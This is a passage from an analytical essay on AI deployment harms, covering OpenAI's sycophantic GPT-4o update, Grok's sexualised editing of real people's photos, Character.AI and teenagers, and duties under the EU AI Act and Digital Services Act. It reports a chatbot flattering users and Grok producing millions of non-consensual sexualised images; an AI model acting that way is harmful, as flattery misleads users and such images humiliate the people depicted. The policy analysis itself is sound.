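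OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure was large. OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence against launching is testers' impressions. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers. OpenAI's explanation of the training error is an early assessment that outsiders can't check, but the company had little reason to invent the ignored warning.

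The warning signs about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, were public. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that late in 2025, users found they could ask Grok to edit pictures of people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates. On 29 December, X released a feature for altering real photographs. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

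The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the first eleven days. The group classified 65 per cent of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that rate to a total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Random error in a sample of that size is under one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is how the group's partly automated analysis classified the images. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one woman may appear in many images and some images may show nobody real.

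Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, took much longer to act. It admitted users from the age of 13 in the United States. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, alleging that his intense relationship with one of its characters had contributed to his suicide. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In October 2025, after more lawsuits and pressure from legislators, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then.

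| | GPT-4o update | Grok image editing | Character.AI and minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company could have known | Expert testers had doubts | Users were publicly asking for such images | Teenagers were forming close relationships with characters |
| Missed signal | Flattery, which user approval concealed | The lack of consent from people in the photographs | Signs of dependence and distress in long conversations |
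| Who acted | OpenAI, after monitoring early use | X and xAI, after a global outcry | Character.AI, after lawsuits and political pressure |
| Time taken | 3 days from the start of the release to the first fix | 11 days from launch to the first limit, 16 to the technical restrictions | 13 months from the first of these lawsuits to the end of open-ended chat |

OpenAI had an older version ready, and the people using the new one could complain directly. Character.AI had to work out who was under 18 and take away something that many of them valued. X could have switched off its new feature as easily as OpenAI restored its old model, but the images were requested by X's users, and many of the people harmed didn't use X. We can't conclude from three cases that this explains X's delay, but it is a good reason not to rely on users to report harm.

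### Complaints from people who are not users

On most chatbots, only the person who asked for an answer can rate it. Someone who asked Grok to undress a classmate and received a convincing picture had no reason to complain. If X had judged the feature by its users' approval, as OpenAI judged its update, the feature might have looked like a success.

The classmate is in a much worse position. She may not have an account on X or know that the picture exists. EU law requires X to accept reports of illegal content from anyone, but she has to find the picture before she can report it, and by then other people may have copied it. Removing one picture also doesn't stop users from making more.

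Complaint statistics can therefore look excellent while most of the harm continues. Three million images in eleven days is about 273,000 a day. If people reported one image in a hundred, X would receive about 2,700 reports a day. At five minutes each, about 28 full-time reviewers could answer every report the same day, but 99 per cent of the images would remain online.

A better channwould let the classmate report without an account, and one report would cover every image of her. X could also block further edits of the photograph while it reviewed the case. Finding other pictures of her automatically would probably require a digital record of her face. She may not want to give the company that record, so this should be her choice. Most importantly, the company should inspect a random sample of the images. Checking a few hundred on the first day would have revealed a rate anywhere near 65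 per cent, even if nobody had complained.

### Restrictions that move the harm

A restriction can send people to worse alternatives. When X limited the feature to paying users, it reduced access, but anyone willing to pay could still make the pictures, and others could turn to "nudification" apps. Teenagers who lost access to Character.AI could move to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to an app and 30 move to another that is twice as risky. The total risk falls from 100 units to 60. If 60 move, it rises to 120. The restriction reduces the risk only if the share who move, multiplied by the relative risk of the new app, is below one. A company can't get either number from its own logs, which record only that the teenagers have left. It could ask a sample of them a month later what they use instead, with their parents' permission where necessary. It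 should also ask what they miss, because some will have lost a source of comfort.

The possibility that users will switch to another tool doesn't justify keeping a harmful feature. Grok's tool was built into a network where people already posted their photographs, and its results were published there. A separate app takes more effort to use and has no built-in audience, so some users would probably not bother. But a company that reports only the fall in harm on its own service will overstate what it has achieved.

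Averages can mislead in a similar way. If an update makes 95 users in 100 better off by 1 unit each and 5 worse off by 10 units each, the average user gains 0.45. Such an update would have done well in OpenAI's A/B test, even if the five were people in a mental health crisis. The remedy is to choose the groups most at risk beforehand and set a separate threshold for each, so that gains elsewhere can't offset harm to that group. Small groups produce noisy figures, so the company may have to collect data for longer, test more people from those groups or act on weaker evidence.

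### Responsibility for effects nobody intended

The people who run Grok could see individual harmful images, but many second-order effects are more diffuse. In the earlier employment agency example, 20 people without the agency's AI tool missed out on work in each half-covered town, although nobody could say which 20. Similarly, a developer that makes a chatbot cautious for legal reasons may change what doctors prescribe.

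The argument for holding a deployer responsible for such effects is that it chose to introduce the system and can change it. If the harm falls entirely on other people, the deployer has little reason to look for it, and those people can't negotiate with the deployer. The agency can adjust its tool so that users don't all apply for the same vacancies, but an unemployed waiter who has never heard of the tool can't do anything about its effects.

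One argument against making deployers liable for spillovers is that ordinary competition also causes losses. A job seeker who pays for a good course in writing applications may take an interview from someone else, and nobody thinks the teacher owes that person compensation. Responsibility is also hard to divide. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* points out that one company may develop a model, run the infrastructure, sell the product and use it too. When a thousand employers use similar rankers and all reject the same applicant, each contributes only a little to the overall harm. Liability could also discourage research, because a deployer that measures a spillover creates evidence against itself.

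Courts have dealt with shared causes before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't identify which company had made it, and California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Unlike those women, the agency's 20 don't know that they have been injured, so a payment into a fund for all job seekers in the town would be more practical than individual damages.

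The most reasonable arrangement is probably to require any large deployer to look for diffuse effects, publish what it finds and make changes that cost little. It should pay compensation only if it ignored a harm that it knew about or could easily have discovered. Some losses would go uncompensated, but deployers would no longer benefit from not looking.

### Duties under European law

The European Union already applies a similar principle to intimate images. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban prohibits companies from putting a system on the market if it is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers systems made for other purposes if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider,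 usually the developer, lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

The ban protects people whether or not they use the system, but it doesn't cover all the kinds of images involved in the Grok scandal. It covers images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and a separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A photograph edited to show a woman in a bikini generally falls outside the ban if her intimate parts stay covered, so a company could comply and still let its users humiliate people this way.

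Most other duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants. The 2026 regulation postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance to assess the effect on people's rights before first using such a system. They must describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms, the human oversight, and how they will deal with harm, including complaints. They must then notify a supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

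This would oblige a deployer to list non-users such as rejected applicants, but not to ask them anything. The quality of the assessments is also in doubt. EUAA's *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025) summarises interviews by the EU's rights agency, which found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess its risks to fundamental rights systematically.

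Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring* describes as the systematic collection and analysis of data from deployers and other sources throughout a system's life. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, but the rules that define those systems as high-risk don't apply until August 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

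Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, objects that this monitoring mostly covers technical compliance and serious incidents, and covers little of what happens to institutions or society over the long term. A vendor could report that its ranker was accurate and never learn that screeners had stopped reading applications. Terren also notes that the Act provides for explanations of some decisions but no clear right to overturn them. The 2026 amendments did not add one.

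The Digital Services Act covers wider effects, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. These risks include harm to people who have never used the service. X has had this duty since 2023, so the duty also covers Grok's functions within X.

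On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It is unsettled whether these duties extend to ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, the assessment could cover how ChatGPT selects news sources but leave out the risks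 to someone who confides in it every night.

| Duty | Who must act | Date | What it requires for non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on intimate images without consent | Providers, and deployers who make such images | Since 2 December 2026 | Explicit consent from the person shown, or safeguards that reliably prevent such images |
| Rights impact assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | 2 December 2027 | A list of affected groups and harms, and a complaints process, but no consultation |
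| Post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally August 2026, with the classification rules following in 2027 and 2028 | Nothing specific, though data may come from sources other than users |
| Systemic-risk assessment | Very large platforms and search engines | In force for X, and from January 2027 for ChatGPT | An assessment of harm to rights and to society, whoever suffers it |

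The DSA also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and that other researchers have a right to publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the rules for approved researchers to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. An affected publisher has no other way to find out how often the summaries replace a visit.

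Enforcement may still be slower than the harm. The European Union's AI Office is responsible for supervising AI built into very large platforms. When a national authority asks it to look into a case, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone can make under the Act.

If the rail operator is in the EU and is a public body or provides a public service, it will have to write a rights assessment for its ranker. But the high-risk rules apply to a model of ranker first sold before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An operator that waits for the legal deadline could therefore use an unchanged ranker for years without assessing it.
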